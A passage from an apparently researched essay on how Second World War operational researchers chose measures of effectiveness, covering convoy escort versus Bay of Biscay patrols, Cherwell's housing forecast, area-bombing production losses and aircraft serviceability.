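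McKean later gave a similar example, which Watts reprints. One bombing system destroys 10 targets for $1 billion and another destroys 200 for $50 billion. The cheaper system destroys more targets per dollar, but McKean warned that it might "merely invite and lose a war inexpensively".

RAND had already made a mistake of this kind. According to Watts, a large study under Edwin Paxson, completed in 1950, compared bombers by ratios such as damage done per pound of aircraft lost. It recommended a turboprop bomber, and the Air Force rejected the advice. RAND's economists replied in 1951 that maximising one physical output per unit of one physical input normally selects a wasteful system. A planner trying to save pounds of aircraft, for example, may spend too much on everything else.

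McKean preferred gains minus costs, but subtraction requires a common unit. A ratio doesn't, so an analyst can divide a count of U-boats by a count of merchant ships without deciding how many ships a U-boat is worth. A practical compromise is to fix either the objective and look for the cheapest way to achieve it, or the budget and look for the largest result. This prevents the scale from shrinking unnoticed, but someone still has to set the objective or budget at a sensible level, and the ratio can't be used to choose that level.

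Ratios can also mislead when parts of a defence affect each other. *Inadequacy of Cost per 'Kill' as Measure of Effectiveness* (1957) used a mathematical model of an attack on a defended area to examine cost per kill, a common measure for comparing weapons. The measure seemed suitable in many cases where the weapons worked independently, but when they interacted it was often misleading unless the analyst calculated it for the defence as a whole.

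Sholto Douglas thought that guns helped fighters in the 1941 night raids by keeping the bombers high. Suppose, for illustration, that guns cost £4 million and shoot down 2 bombers, while fighters cost £6 million and shoot down 12. A kill costs £2 million with guns and £500,000 with fighters, so a planner who moves all the money to fighters expects 20 kills. But without guns the bombers fly low, where the fighters' radar works badly, and each fighter shoots down half as many. The defence then gets 10 kills for the same £10 million, down from 14.

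### Why simple criteria often worked in wartime

In *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, Hitch wrote that wartime analysts had dealt with the immediate future and a small number of factors, and could usually find an obvious criterion. He did not think they had generally chosen badly. His example was the choice of formation for bombers attacking deep in Germany. The aircraft, bombs, targets and enemy defences were already fixed, so the analyst could look for the formation that lost the fewest aircraft for a given amount of destruction. Maximising destruction for a given loss would have led to the same choice, as long as the scale of the attack was the same.

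Hitch estimated that such a problem involved at most 16 cases. An analyst planning a bomber force ten years ahead might have ten things to vary. Two options for each give more than 1,000 combinations (2¹⁰), and four give more than a million. Watts adds that wartime analysts got quick feedback from combat, whereas the Air Force would have to live with RAND's recommendations for 10 to 15 years.

The convoy study had some of these advantages. The ships and escorts already existed, and the authorities could try larger convoys and see what happened. But the obvious measure, losses per attack, was wrong, and its replacement left out the delay to cargo. With quick feedback, the authorities would have noticed a rise in sinkings much more readily than a slow fall in deliveries, which could have had many causes.

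After the war, familiar standards could mislead even when the problem looked simple. Hitch described American interceptors whose armament gave each one an estimated 50 per cent chance of destroying a bomber it met. Experienced officers thought this excellent because it far exceeded anything achieved in the Second World War. But the new threat was one or a few massive atomic attacks, and getting an interceptor into position cost so much that extra armament would add little to the total cost. RAND calculated that more armament would raise the chance of a kill by nearly half while reducing the aircraft's performance by about 5 per cent. Hitch was sure that some officers had already worked this out in their heads, but the Air Force did not change its policy until it saw the analysis.

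## Common units for comparing unlike operations

Analysts need a common unit to subtract losses from gains, and to choose between jobs that produce different results. In late 1942 a British commander could send aircraft to escort a convoy, bomb a U-boat base or patrol the Bay of Biscay. Success might mean a convoy that arrived intact, a damaged dock or a sunk U-boat. Analysts could not add these results together directly, so they converted them to a single unit. Each conversion needed an assumption about how much one result was worth relative to another, and a different assumption could change the answer.

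### Cruiser-months

When the Admiralty's operational research directorate studied how to protect British cruisers from shells, bombs, mines and torpedoes, it measured both sinkings and damage in cruiser-months lost. For a damaged cruiser, the analysts counted the months it spent out of service. For a sunk cruiser, they counted 36 months, roughly the time it took to build a new one.

According to Morse and Kimball, the navy lost about three times as many cruiser-months to a torpedo casualty as to a bomb casualty. Bombs looked like the main danger because they caused more than half of the casualties, counting sunk and damaged ships together. But the navy would have lost as much time to about 17 torpedo casualties as to 50 bomb casualties.

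The common unit also let the analysts group losses by the kind of damage. Near misses that exploded in the water beside the hull sank most of the cruisers lost to bombing. Adding these losses to those from torpedoes and mines showed that underwater damage caused well over half of the cruiser-months lost. Morse and Kimball concluded that new cruisers needed better underwater protection, even if that meant less armour above the waterline.

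Counting in cruiser-months treats losing one cruiser for three years as equal to losing twelve for three months each. A navy that expected a major battle within weeks would much rather lose one cruiser for three years.

### Ships saved per 100 sorties

Morse and Kimball's comparison of aircraft tasks covers the last six months of 1942 and the waters within flying range of Britain. They measured effort in sorties and results in merchant ships saved.

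Analysts could measure the value of air escort directly from convoy losses. U-boats attacked or threatened convoys about one-tenth of the time. Among threatened convoys, those with air escort lost fewer ships than those without, a difference of about 30 ships saved per 100 sorties. But a command that did not know which convoys were in danger had to escort all of them. Nine sorties in ten then went to convoys that no U-boat was threatening, so 100 sorties saved only about 3 ships.

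Bombing the U-boat bases on the Bay of Biscay required a conversion. The raids sank no U-boats in port, but they damaged repair facilities and so kept boats from going back to sea. From photographs, analysts estimated the delay at 15 U-boat months, where one U-boat month is one boat kept off patrol for a month. A U-boat on patrol sank about 0.8 ships a month, and the raids took 1,100 sorties:

15 × 0.8 = 12 ships saved

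12 / 1,100 × 100 = 1.1 ships saved per 100 sorties

For patrols over the Bay, the analysts had to put a value on a sunk U-boat. Every 100 sorties produced about six sightings and sank half a U-boat on average. They also delayed boats crossing the Bay by about one U-boat month, worth about one ship. A U-boat lasted about ten months on patrol before the Allies sank it, and in that time it sank 10 × 0.8 = 8 ships. If sinking a U-boat saved eight ships, 100 sorties saved

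0.5 × 8 + 1 = 5 ships

The second way of valuing a sunk U-boat was by how long the Germans needed to replace it. They were building enough boats in 1942, but training a crew in the Baltic took about six months. Morse and Kimball therefore counted a sunk U-boat as six U-boat months, worth about six ships, so the patrols saved 0.5 × 6 + 1 = 4 ships. They seem to have rounded 0.8 ships a month up to one. With the unrounded figure, six months are worth 4.8 ships and the patrols saved 3.4.

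| Task | Ships saved per 100 sorties |
|---|---|
| Escorting threatened convoys | 30 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 |
| Escorting all convoys | 3 |
| Bombing U-boat bases | 1 |

### How far the ranking holds

McCue repeated the calculation with 1.6 ships sunk per U-boat month at sea, a figure from Sternhell and Thorndike. He suspects that Morse and Kimball's 0.8 included time in port, where U-boats spent about half their time. Doubling the figure raises the estimates to 10 ships saved for the Bay patrols and 2 for bombing bases. The estimates for escort don't change, so the ranking stays the same. Bombing bases would save more ships than escorting all convoys only if each U-boat sank more than 2.2 ships a month, and post-war records suggest the number was about one.

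The order of the two middle tasks, Bay patrols and escorting all convoys, is less certain. If a sunk U-boat is worth V ships, the patrols saved 0.5V + 1 ships per 100 sorties, which equals the 3 saved by escort when V is 4. In February 1943 Blackett valued a sunk U-boat at only three ships, which puts the patrols at 2.5, below escort. The rate of half a U-boat sunk per 100 sorties may also be too high. McCue's figures for June to September 1942 give 0.22 sinkings per 1,000 hours (roughly 100 sorties), although that rate is based on only three sinkings. At that rate, and with a sunk U-boat valued at eight ships, the patrols saved 2.8 ships per 100 sorties.

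Morse and Kimball did not expect such comparisons to be accurate. They advised treating two options as effectively equal unless their results differed by at least a hemibel, a factor of about three. They thought that considerations nobody could quantify might outweigh a factor of two, but not a factor of ten. By this rule, escorting threatened convoys was clearly the best use of aircraft, and patrolling the Bay was better than bombing the bases. The difference between patrolling the Bay and escorting all convoys was too small to matter, but Morse and Kimball still suggested that a command with aircraft to spare after protecting threatened convoys should probably send some to the Bay.

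Better information about which convoys were in danger would have helped more than choosing correctly between those two. If one escort sortie in five, instead of one in ten, had reached a threatened convoy, escort would have saved 6 ships per 100 sorties.

The low score for bombing the bases has some independent support. An article from the Naval Submarine League reports that Blackett's analysis and some experimental raids showed that attacks on the U-boats' concrete shelters would achieve almost nothing. But Morse and Kimball pointed out that the command might be able to borrow bombers that could not escort convoys or patrol the Bay. The alternative for those bombers was another bombing target, which the table doesn't include.

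### U-boats sunk when the aim is safe shipping

McCue traces the choice between hunting U-boats and escorting convoys back to the First World War, when naval officers argued over how to use their surface ships. He regards this as a dispute about measures. A navy that wants to sink the most U-boats should hunt them, and one that wants to save the most merchant ships should escort convoys. *Antisubmarine Measures and Their Effectiveness*, another part of Sternhell and Thorndike's report, states that the aim was to keep the oceans usable. The Allies never had the forces to sink every U-boat, and even their highly effective campaign mainly stopped the German fleet from growing. On this view, the value of sinking a U-boat is measured by the ships it would otherwise have sunk.

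The number of ships saved by sinking a submarine is hard to estimate because it depends on how much longer the submarine would have operated. In the report's example, a submarine makes ten patrols and sinks two ships on each, but sinking it saves only ten ships because it is probably about halfway through its life. Morse and Kimball credited the whole average life. Halving is correct if submarines retire after a fixed number of patrols. But if every month at sea carries the same risk of being sunk, a submarine that has survived a year has the same average life ahead of it as a new one, and the whole average life is the right figure.

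The six-month valuation holds only if the Germans could train an extra crew to make up for each loss. Morse and Kimball called crew training the bottleneck. If the training units were already full, they could not produce an extra crew, and Germany was one boat short for as long as the sunk boat would have lasted, so eight ships is the better value. The same objection applies to the 36-month figure for a cruiser if the shipyards had no room to start a replacement.

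The value of a sunk U-boat also changed quickly. According to the Air Ministry history, the Allies lost eight ships, or 45,000 tons, for each U-boat sunk up to the end of 1942. The loss per U-boat sunk fell to 28,000 tons from January to April 1943, and to 5,000 in the second half of April. At the same average ship size, those figures equal five ships and less than one. Most of the fall came from U-boats being sunk sooner, since the tonnage each boat sank per month fell much less, from about 4,000 to 2,500. One more sinking in late April therefore saved few ships, because other forces would probably have caught the same boat soon afterwards. The Allies would have lost far more ships if they had stopped the hunt altogether, because all the U-boats would have survived longer.

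McCue found an even lower value for sinkings in the Bay. He built a model that followed the U-boats month by month between the French ports, the Bay and the Atlantic, and ran it with and without the patrols. In the model, the patrols sank more than 80 U-boats, compared with the 44 he counts in reality, but these sinkings saved only 26 merchant ships, about a third of a ship per U-boat. The ports could not repair boats as fast as they came in, so a boat that got home safely usually joined a queue. The patrols saved many more ships by making the U-boats cross slowly underwater. Without the patrols, the boats crossed on the surface and sank 145 more ships.

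He also kept the patrols and varied how the U-boats crossed.

| How U-boats crossed the Bay | Merchant ships sunk in the model, 1942–43 |
|---|---|
| Submerged as much as possible throughout | 1,568 |
| As they did historically | 1,707 |
| On the surface throughout | 1,822 |

A commander judged by U-boats sunk would have wanted them to cross the Bay on the surface, where aircraft could find them, but the Allies lost the most shipping when U-boats crossed that way. According to the Air Ministry history, 162 U-boats crossed from August to October 1943, when they stayed submerged by day, and only three were lost. Judged by sinkings, the patrols had almost stopped working, but they still delayed the U-boats.

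Hunting U-boats could protect shipping better than escorting convoys when the command could not tell which convoys were in danger and the U-boats had to pass through a known area. Heavy losses could also have effects that a fixed value per U-boat leaves out. *Antisubmarine Measures and Their Effectiveness* points out that if crews survive only four patrols on average, very few will gain the experience of ten, and the survivors may avoid attacks that would have succeeded. In May 1943 the Allies sank 42 U-boats, and the Germans temporarily withdrew from the North Atlantic and never again attacked there with the same intensity. The withdrawal protected every convoy on the route, including those without air cover. *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) attributes this victory to a long build-up of escorts, weapons, training and air cover, so hunting alone does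 not explain it.

### The ships saved by one Liberator

Blackett made a similar calculation in February 1943 for the Cabinet's committee on anti-U-boat warfare. He wanted more long-range aircraft, most of them American-built Liberator bombers, to cover convoys far out in the Atlantic. MacKay (2023) sets out the steps in *Slide-Rule Strategy*.

Over 43 days in which convoys had no air cover, U-boats sank 75 ships, or 1.74 a day. Over 38 days with cover, they sank 24, or 0.63 a day. Air cover therefore saved about 1.1 ships a day. It took 147 sorties over the 38 days, or 3.9 a day, which is 3.5 sorties for each ship saved. A Liberator lasted about 45 sorties over the Atlantic, so it saved about 13 ships in its lifetime.

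The aircraft also attacked 43 U-boats in those 147 sorties, and about 8 per cent of attacks sank the boat:

45 × (43 / 147) × 0.08 = about 1 U-boat sunk per Liberator

At three ships for a sunk U-boat, the total is 13 + 3 = 16 ships.

The first part of the estimate works out to 29 ships saved per 100 sorties, very close to Morse and Kimball's 30 for threatened convoys. The agreement is weaker evidence if both calculations used some of the same convoy records. Both also assume that covered and uncovered convoys faced similar danger. MacKay notes that U-boats found it hard to operate under air cover, so they may have gathered where there was none. If so, some of the ships counted as saved reflect attacks that moved to other convoys. Extending the cover would still have helped, because the U-boats would have had fewer places to go.

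Morse and Kimball also counted sinkings as a benefit of the Bay patrols but not of escort. Blackett's Liberators sank about 2.3 U-boats per 100 sorties, more than four times the rate in the Bay. Even a commander who cared only about sinking U-boats should have sent aircraft to threatened convoys first, because that was where the U-boats were. If aircraft escorting all convoys sank a tenth as many U-boats per sortie as Blackett's Liberators, and each U-boat sunk was worth eight ships, escort would gain almost 2 ships per 100 sorties. Its total would then be about 5, the same as for the Bay.

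McCue criticises the earlier comparison for leaving out aircraft losses. Measuring effort in aircraft lifetimes instead of sorties takes them into account. MacKay suggests that a Liberator might have lasted 20 sorties over Germany. If raids on the U-boat bases had been as dangerous, a bomber would have saved 0.2 ships in its lifetime by attacking bases and 1.4 by escorting all convoys. Escort's advantage rises from a factor of less than three to six, which is enough to count under Morse and Kimball's rule.

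### How a unit can prejudge the answer

Morse and Kimball warned that a poorly chosen unit could prejudice a comparison by leaving out something important. They thought it was sometimes almost impossible to find a usable unit that did not prejudge the problem to some extent. In those cases, the analyst had to tell the commander what the unit left out.

Counting ships saved favours operations at sea, since a raid on a German tank factory scores nothing. This mattered because the Liberators that Blackett wanted could also have bombed Germany. His critics dismissed the paper as "slide rule strategy", and Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, replied that the proposals would prevent only a negligible proportion of the U-boats' successes. MacKay objects that Harris gave no figures, and he is right that 16 ships per aircraft would add up to many ships over several squadrons. But Blackett's figure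 could not measure what Germany would gain if the bombers went elsewhere. MacKay is confident that 45 sorties over Germany would have done less for the Allied war effort, though he notes that Blackett's paper does not make that comparison.

In March 1943 the committee discussed whether the Bay patrols were taking too many aircraft from protecting convoys and bombing Germany. Slessor decided to strengthen the patrols, but not at the expense of either task. He therefore did not have to value one task in terms of another.

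A poorly chosen unit of effort can mislead as much as a poorly chosen unit of result. Morse and Kimball compared submarines with aircraft for sinking enemy merchant ships, in an area with one ship per 1,000 square miles. A submarine spent ten days a month there, searched 60,000 square miles and sank one in eight of the ships it sighted, or about eight a month. An aircraft spent 40 hours a month there, searched 20,000 square miles and sank one in 40 of the ships it sighted, or half a ship a month. The submarine was better by a factor of 16, far more than a hemibel. But this figure is for one submarine against one aircraft, and a navy could buy and crew several aircraft for the price of a submarine. Morse and Kimball therefore wanted the commander to consider cost, losses and the other jobs an aircraft could do.

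Labour is a more general unit, and McCue used it to check whether the Bay patrols were worthwhile. An hour's flying took about 33 man-hours including maintenance, so sinking a U-boat took about 78,000 man-hours. Building one took between 250,000 and 800,000. By this measure the patrols destroyed much more labour than they used, but McCue remarks that such a gain was not going to win the war. A sunk U-boat represents the same lost labour whether it was about to attack a convoy or to wait months for repairs.

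To compare bombing cities with sinking ships, Morse and Kimball suggested counting the man-months the enemy would need to replace what each attack destroyed. They warned that a comparison this broad required records from several services and was usually futile to attempt below a high level of command.

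## Tons, acres and lost production in the bombing of Germany

Bomber Command attacked German cities to weaken the country's ability and will to fight, but nobody in Britain could observe either directly. The staffs could count the aircraft and bombs they sent, and photographs later showed which districts had burned. They had to make assumptions about how that damage would reduce tank production or shorten the war, and some of the most important ones were wrong.

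### From sorties to the effect on the war

The measures in the table run from the easiest to count to the closest to the purpose.

| Measure | Main users | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorties flown | Bomber Command and its groups | Squadron records |
| Tons dropped | Air Staff, in planning the size of the force | Bomb loads |
| Bombs near the aiming point | Bomber Command and its analysts | Photographs taken at bomb release |
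| Acres devastated or houses destroyed | Bomber Command, Air Staff, Ministry of Home Security | Photographs taken after the raid |
| Production lost | Ministry of Economic Warfare, post-war surveys | Location and output of factories, and an estimate of output without bombing |
| Effect on the war | Chiefs of Staff and Cabinet | All of the above, plus German strategy and morale |

A good result on one measure did not guarantee a good result on the next. In August 1941 the civil servant David Bensusan-Butt compared 633 target photographs with what crews had claimed. He found that fewer than a third of the aircraft that bombed had come within five miles of the target, which means anywhere in a circle of nearly 80 square miles. Most of the tonnage that the command had recorded against German targets had therefore fallen in open country or elsewhere.

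Accuracy was an imperfect guide to damage too. After one raid on Berlin in 1943, analysts plotted 468 bombing photographs and found only 5 within three miles of the aiming point. The raid still destroyed 2,115 houses and 13 industrial works, because Berlin was so large that bombs could miss by miles and hit another part of the city.

The widest gap was between damage and production. In April 1942 Bomber Command attacked the Baltic port of Rostock four nights in a row and destroyed 70 per cent of the old town. Joseph Goebbels, the German propaganda minister, briefly thought that community life there was practically over. But the Heinkel aircraft works, the main industrial target, was back at full output within three days, according to *The Offensive at Risk*, a chapter of the Canadian official history.

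### Cherwell's housing forecast

Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, set out the best-known forecast in a minute of 30 March 1942. From raids on Birmingham, Hull and other British towns, he took an average of 20 to 40 dwellings demolished, and 100 to 200 people made homeless, for each ton of bombs that fell on a built-up area. He expected a bomber to fly about 14 sorties with three tons each time, or roughly 40 tons in its life. British factories were due to produce 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943, and he assumed that half their bombs would hit built-up areas:

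10,000 bombers × 40 tons × ½ = 200,000 tons

200,000 tons × 100 to 200 people = 20 to 40 million people

Cherwell concluded that most of the about 22 million Germans in the 58 largest towns would lose their homes. He added that people seemed to mind losing their homes more than having friends or even relatives killed. People in Hull had shown signs of strain after the city lost a tenth of its houses. He expected the German towns to suffer ten times as much, which he thought would break the people's spirit.

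The upper figure exceeds the population of the towns, which shows a weakness in the method. Cherwell applied an average yield from lightly damaged towns to towns he expected bombers to destroy almost completely. As a town burns down, more bombs fall on ruins and the marginal yield drops.

Cherwell's ratio was also optimistic for a first raid. Two nights earlier, bombers had carried 303 tons to Lübeck, an old timbered port that was poorly defended and easy to find under a nearly full moon. They made 15,000 people homeless, about 50 for each ton carried. His forecast implied 50 to 100 per ton carried, allowing for the half of the bombs that missed. Lübeck was one of the command's greatest successes so far, but it only reached the bottom of the range he expected on average.

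### The objections of Tizard and Blackett

Sir Henry Tizard, scientific adviser to the Air Staff, wrote to Cherwell on 15 April. He expected 7,000 bombers instead of 10,000, and thought it unlikely that more than a quarter of the bombs would land on target. These two changes reduce the tonnage on towns from 200,000 to 70,000, a factor of almost three. Tizard also warned that the new navigational aids would not be ready before 1943. Wilkie's *Massacre by miscalculation* quotes a later account by C. P. Snow, a novelist and former scientific civil servant, in which Tizard found the forecast five times too high and Blackett, working independently, found it six times too high. Snow wrote that everyone agreed the offensive was not worth concentrating on if the two men were right.

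In his reply, the *Letter, Lord Cherwell to Henry Tizard* (1942), Cherwell maintained that even on Tizard's low figures the bombing would be catastrophic for Germany. This was a reasonable answer to the arithmetic, since at Cherwell's ratio Tizard's 70,000 tons would still have made 7 to 14 million people homeless. Cherwell also said that he had made his own calculations for the Prime Minister's benefit and had not meant them as a statistical analysis.

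Snow added that a post-war survey had found the forecast ten times too high. The source of this number is doubtful. Zuckerman (1961), in *Letter, SZ to Earl of Birkenhead*, traced it to a lecture by Blackett and noted that the American survey's report on housing did not mention Cherwell's overestimate. People also remembered the forecast differently. Spartacus Educational's *Henry Tizard* reproduces a version in which Cherwell promised to destroy half the houses in the larger towns, which his minute did not claim.

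The *Summary Report* of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which examined the results for the American government, put the number of Germans made homeless at 7.5 million. The Royal Air Force dropped about 524,000 tons on German cities during the war. If those bombs caused all the homelessness, each ton made roughly 14 people homeless, between a quarter and a seventh of what Cherwell had implied. His true error was larger because American bombs also destroyed homes, and larger still by his own deadline of mid-1943, when most of the bombing had yet to happen. The evidence therefore supports Tizard and Blackett, and Cherwell's estimate may have been ten times too high.

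Even a more accurate housing forecast would not have shown how homelessness affected the war effort. Two scientists, J. D. Bernal and Solly Zuckerman, were studying Hull and Birmingham and had supplied Cherwell with information. Their report appeared on 8 April, nine days after his minute. They found anxiety, but no mass anti-social behaviour and no measurable effect on health in either town. Air raids had reduced the two towns' production by no more than 5 per cent. An officer who had studied Bristol had first thought morale more vulnerable than factories, but now admitted that morale had recovered very quickly and that bombers should aim at the factory itself.

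### Portal's six million homes

Late in 1942 the British chiefs of staff wanted to persuade the Americans to intensify the bombing and postpone an invasion of France. Sir Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, supplied a forecast for a combined force of 4,000 to 6,000 bombers. *The Expansion of Bomber Command*, another chapter of the Canadian history, summarises it. Portal expected the force to drop 50,000 tons a month by the end of 1943 and 90,000 a month a year later. Most of his figures can be compared with the American survey's estimates.

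| | Portal's forecast | American survey's estimate for the whole war |
|---|---|---|
| Homes destroyed | 6 million | 3.6 million, including those heavily damaged |
| People made homeless | 25 million | 7.5 million |
| Killed | almost 1 million | about 300,000 |
| Injured | 1 million | 780,000 |

A lack of bombs did not cause the shortfall. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946), Allied aircraft dropped 1.36 million tons within Germany. Portal's planned monthly rates would have totalled about 840,000 tons in 1944.

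Portal also expected the campaign to destroy a third of German industry. He believed the economy was already stretched to the limit, so any further loss would force Germany to choose between armaments and its internal economy. But it still had room to expand, and by the end of 1942 armament production had risen 80 per cent in a year. Even an accurate count of destroyed factories would have been a misleading guide to lost weapons production, because Germany could move labour and materials into armaments from less essential work.

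The other service chiefs did not fully support Portal. On 24 November he issued a revised memorandum that described bombing as preparation for an invasion.

### What the surveys found about production

During the war, the Ministry of Home Security's damage-assessment branch, R.E.8, estimated lost production from measured damage to factories and the distribution of German labour among industries. It put Germany's loss from March to December 1943 at 9 per cent of total production. Webster and Frankland (1961) judged this estimate reasonably accurate in the British official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*.

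R.E.8 and the Ministry of Economic Warfare made their serious mistake at the next step, when they assumed that armaments production had fallen at least as much as other production. The table gives the British Bombing Survey Unit's postwar figures for production lost to the area attacks. The Unit calculated each loss with and without the industries that processed iron and steel, and preferred the lower figures.

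| Period | Total production lost | Armament production lost |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 1943 | 2.7–3.5% | 1.8–3.2% |
| July–December 1943 | 8.2–10.5% | 3.8–6.9% |
| January–June 1944 | 4.4–5.7% | 1.0–2.4% |

Makers of clothing and other consumer goods bore much of the loss, and Germany did not need to replace many of those goods during the war. The 58 towns the British studied also contained only 41 per cent of German industry, and their factories generally stood in the districts that suffered least. A photograph of a burned city centre therefore showed the part of the town where bombing did the least harm to arms production.

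In June 1943 Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, claimed large increases in arms production. The Ministry of Economic Warfare could not deny that output of some weapons had risen, but argued that Germany must be making less of others. In July it reported that total arms and engineering output had peaked in early 1941. In fact, arms production in the first half of 1943 was 50 per cent above the 1942 level.

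### Production that would otherwise have been made

A rise in output does not prove that bombing failed, since output might have risen further without it. If armament production rose from 100 to 150 despite a 3.2 per cent loss from bombing, it would otherwise have reached about 155. Analysts could find the 150 in German records, but to estimate the 155 they had to decide how much slack the economy had, how much Speer's reorganisation would have achieved anyway and which industries to include. In the British figures for late 1943, including iron and steel processing almost doubled the estimated loss of armaments.

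The American survey used a different method and put the loss of total production at 9 per cent in 1943 and 17 per cent in 1944. Watts reports its estimate for munitions as about 5 per cent in late 1943 and somewhat above 15 per cent in late 1944. These figures include the American attacks and a period of much heavier bombing, so they do not contradict the low British figures for area attacks up to mid-1944. The survey also found that in 1944 Germany lost more output by dispersing its factories and taking other precautions than from direct damage. An analyst who measured damaged floor space would have missed most of this indirect loss.

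John Kenneth Galbraith, the economist who directed the survey's work on the German economy, gave most weight to what the factories produced. Monthly output of tanks and other armoured guns grew from 136 in 1940 to 1,005 in 1943 and 1,583 in 1944. He concluded that the Allies had given up more output to mount the campaign than Germany had lost because of it, and called the campaign perhaps the greatest miscalculation of the war.

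Galbraith's deputy, Burton Klein, looked at what kinds of weapons Germany was making. By the Normandy landings in June 1944, about a third of munitions output consisted of fighters, anti-aircraft guns and other equipment for air defence. Klein thought the earlier bombing had achieved more through this diversion than through the damage it did. An 88-millimetre gun guarding Berlin counted towards German output in Galbraith's measure, even though it was not available to the army in Russia.

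Watts therefore argues that Galbraith's judgement depends on too narrow a criterion. He adds that factory output overstates the forces Germany could use. At one factory, all but 92 of 1,000 aircraft were destroyed on the ground after the air force had accepted them. But the diversion is also hard to measure. Watts credits the bombing with Germany's expensive V-1 and V-2 missile programmes, although work on the V-2 had begun in 1934. Tizard had argued in 1942 that a much smaller offensive could tie down the German defences. To test that claim, an analyst would need to know how much Germany would have spent on defence against half as many bombers, which the total diverted does not show.

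### Man-months of replacement

Morse and Kimball suggested measuring damage by the man-months of labour that the enemy would need to replace its losses. This unit would have let analysts compare an attack on a tank factory with an attack on a freighter. They doubted that destroying houses mattered as much as destroying munitions factories, unless it made munitions workers less efficient.

An analyst at a bomber headquarters could not fill in that table. He had photographs of the city, but the navy held the records of ships sunk, and civilian ministries assessed German industry. Only a high command had access to all three.

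Even analysts with that access could be badly wrong. R.E.8 calculated that in the spring of 1944 the German machine-tool industry might be using 59 per cent of its output to replace bombed tools. Webster and Frankland put the true share at probably no more than 10 per cent. Germany had enough machine tools for nearly all essential purposes and was using part of the industry to make weapons.

Measuring damage in man-months also assumes that the enemy will replace what it has lost. If a house would take 20 man-months to rebuild and nobody rebuilds it until after the war, its destruction takes no labour from the wartime economy. A raid on housing could therefore score highly in man-months while having little effect on weapons production. An analyst would have to count only what Germany actually replaced, and the British lacked that information.

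### Why acres persisted

Reconnaissance aircraft could photograph a destroyed district as soon as the weather allowed. Interpreters outlined the damage and measured its area, and anyone could compare the result with that of the previous raid. The area destroyed varied with things that Bomber Command controlled, such as the number of aircraft, the mix of bombs and the marking of the target.

Information about production arrived more slowly and was much less certain. German factory managers reported damage by telephone and teleprinter, so the codebreakers who read German radio messages learned little about it. The Ministry of Economic Warfare's survey for the second half of 1943 appeared at the end of February 1944. By June an Air Ministry official was complaining that one series of economic reports was "late and long-winded".

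Area measurements of bomb damage could be precise but misleading. British assessors measured damage mainly in square feet and sometimes converted it into numbers of buildings or dwellings by what Webster and Frankland call an arbitrary decision. The right conversion varied between towns and even between districts. A roofless factory also looked much the same from the air whether its machines were wrecked or running again under a tarpaulin.

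Measuring damage in acres also suited the theory behind the campaign. Harris dismissed people who believed in attacking a few vital industries as "panacea mongers", because Germany could disperse its factories, use its stocks or find substitutes. He wanted to devastate all the major towns until organised industrial work stopped. On this theory, each additional acre brought Germany closer to collapse, and it mattered little which factories stood on it. In 1943 Harris described nineteen towns as virtually destroyed and "a liability rather than an asset" to Germany. Portal and General Ira Eaker, the American bomber commander, endorsed this claim in a report to the Allied chiefs of staff.

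Much of the work of Bomber Command's own analysts concerned how to bomb with fewer losses. The Air Ministry's history of Royal Air Force operational research includes collisions, evasive action and aircrew casualties among the topics under bombing efficiency. An analyst could study all of these without knowing what the bombs did to German production. The physicist Freeman Dyson, one of those analysts, told Web of Stories that the command needed somebody to say that its basic strategy was wrong, and that nobody did. He thought Blackett would have done so.

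*The area bombing of Germany in World War II* (Kirby and Capey, 1997) argues that misapplied operational research helped justify the campaign, and questions how independent the section could be under Harris. Wakelam's *Bomber Harris and Precision Bombing* defends Harris and his advisers against the charge that they were inflexible or hostile to technology. Both views can be partly right, since a commander may welcome advice on how to hit a city without letting his analysts question whether to attack it.

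### Judging the measure and judging the campaign

The evidence against using acres destroyed to measure lost arms production is strong, but it does not show that Bomber Command would have achieved more in 1943 by attacking selected industries. Webster and Frankland conclude that precision attacks and selective bombing accomplished less overall than area bombing in that period, partly because the bombers could not yet find and hit such targets reliably. Even with an excellent measure of aircraft production, a commander could have lacked the means to reduce it.

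A strategic judgement also has to consider what else the same effort could have done. Britain devoted 40 to 50 per cent of its war production to its air forces, according to the American survey. Tizard and Blackett wanted more of the bombers to fight U-boats. Analysts could measure that work in ships saved per sortie, but it would score zero on a count of German houses destroyed.

The moral judgement does not depend on which measure was accurate. *The Expansion of Bomber Command* concludes that killing and injuring civilians was becoming a principal purpose of the command in 1942, while the government avoided drawing attention to it. People who think it wrong to attack civilians deliberately would object even if every destroyed acre had stopped production at a tank factory. Anyone who thinks that defeating Germany could justify such attacks needs evidence that they helped to do so, which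 the number of houses destroyed does not provide.

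## When units are judged by the measure

A measure can mislead its readers even if everyone reports the figures honestly. Accidents per flying hour misled readers because the rate fell when flights became longer. A measure can also change how people behave once they know their superiors judge them by it. If the Air Ministry had ranked stations by accidents per flying hour, a station commander could have moved up the list by scheduling longer flights. An analyst can correct a misleading rate with a better formula, but people who want a good score can adapt to the new formula too.

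Many measures used in the Second World War misled analysts, but there is much less evidence of people working to score well on a measure. The closest well-documented case is serviceability, the share of a unit's aircraft fit to fly at a given time.

### Why high serviceability can mean little flying

A squadron needs serviceable aircraft to fly, so commanders watched serviceability. The orders of battle in Hendrie's *Coastal Command 1939-1945* list average daily availability beside the number of aircraft. At Bomber Command, Harris complained in December 1942 that the Stirling, a heavy bomber, had contributed nothing worthwhile for some time. According to *Bomber Harris*, Stirling squadrons could seldom keep even half their aircraft serviceable.

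The Stirling had defects, but sound aircraft also become unserviceable through flying, because every flight brings the next inspection closer and gives parts a chance to fail. Coastal Command's analysts examined the consequences in a report of 15 November 1942. E. J. Williams had started the work, and the biologist Cecil Gordon supervised it. According to the Air Ministry history, they found that a squadron could fly the most hours only at "the right, not necessarily high, level of serviceability". They also noted that a squadron flying 1,752 hours a month creates twice as much technical work as one flying 876, but the command was then allotting ground crew by the number of aircraft.

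These hours can be used in a simple illustration. Suppose a squadron has 20 aircraft, and every hour of flying leads to five hours out of service for inspection, repair and waiting. A month has about 730 hours, so the average number of aircraft out of service is

hours flown × 5 / 730

| Hours flown in the month | Aircraft out of service | Serviceability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 876 | 6 | 70% |
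| 1,314 | 9 | 55% |
| 1,752 | 12 | 40% |

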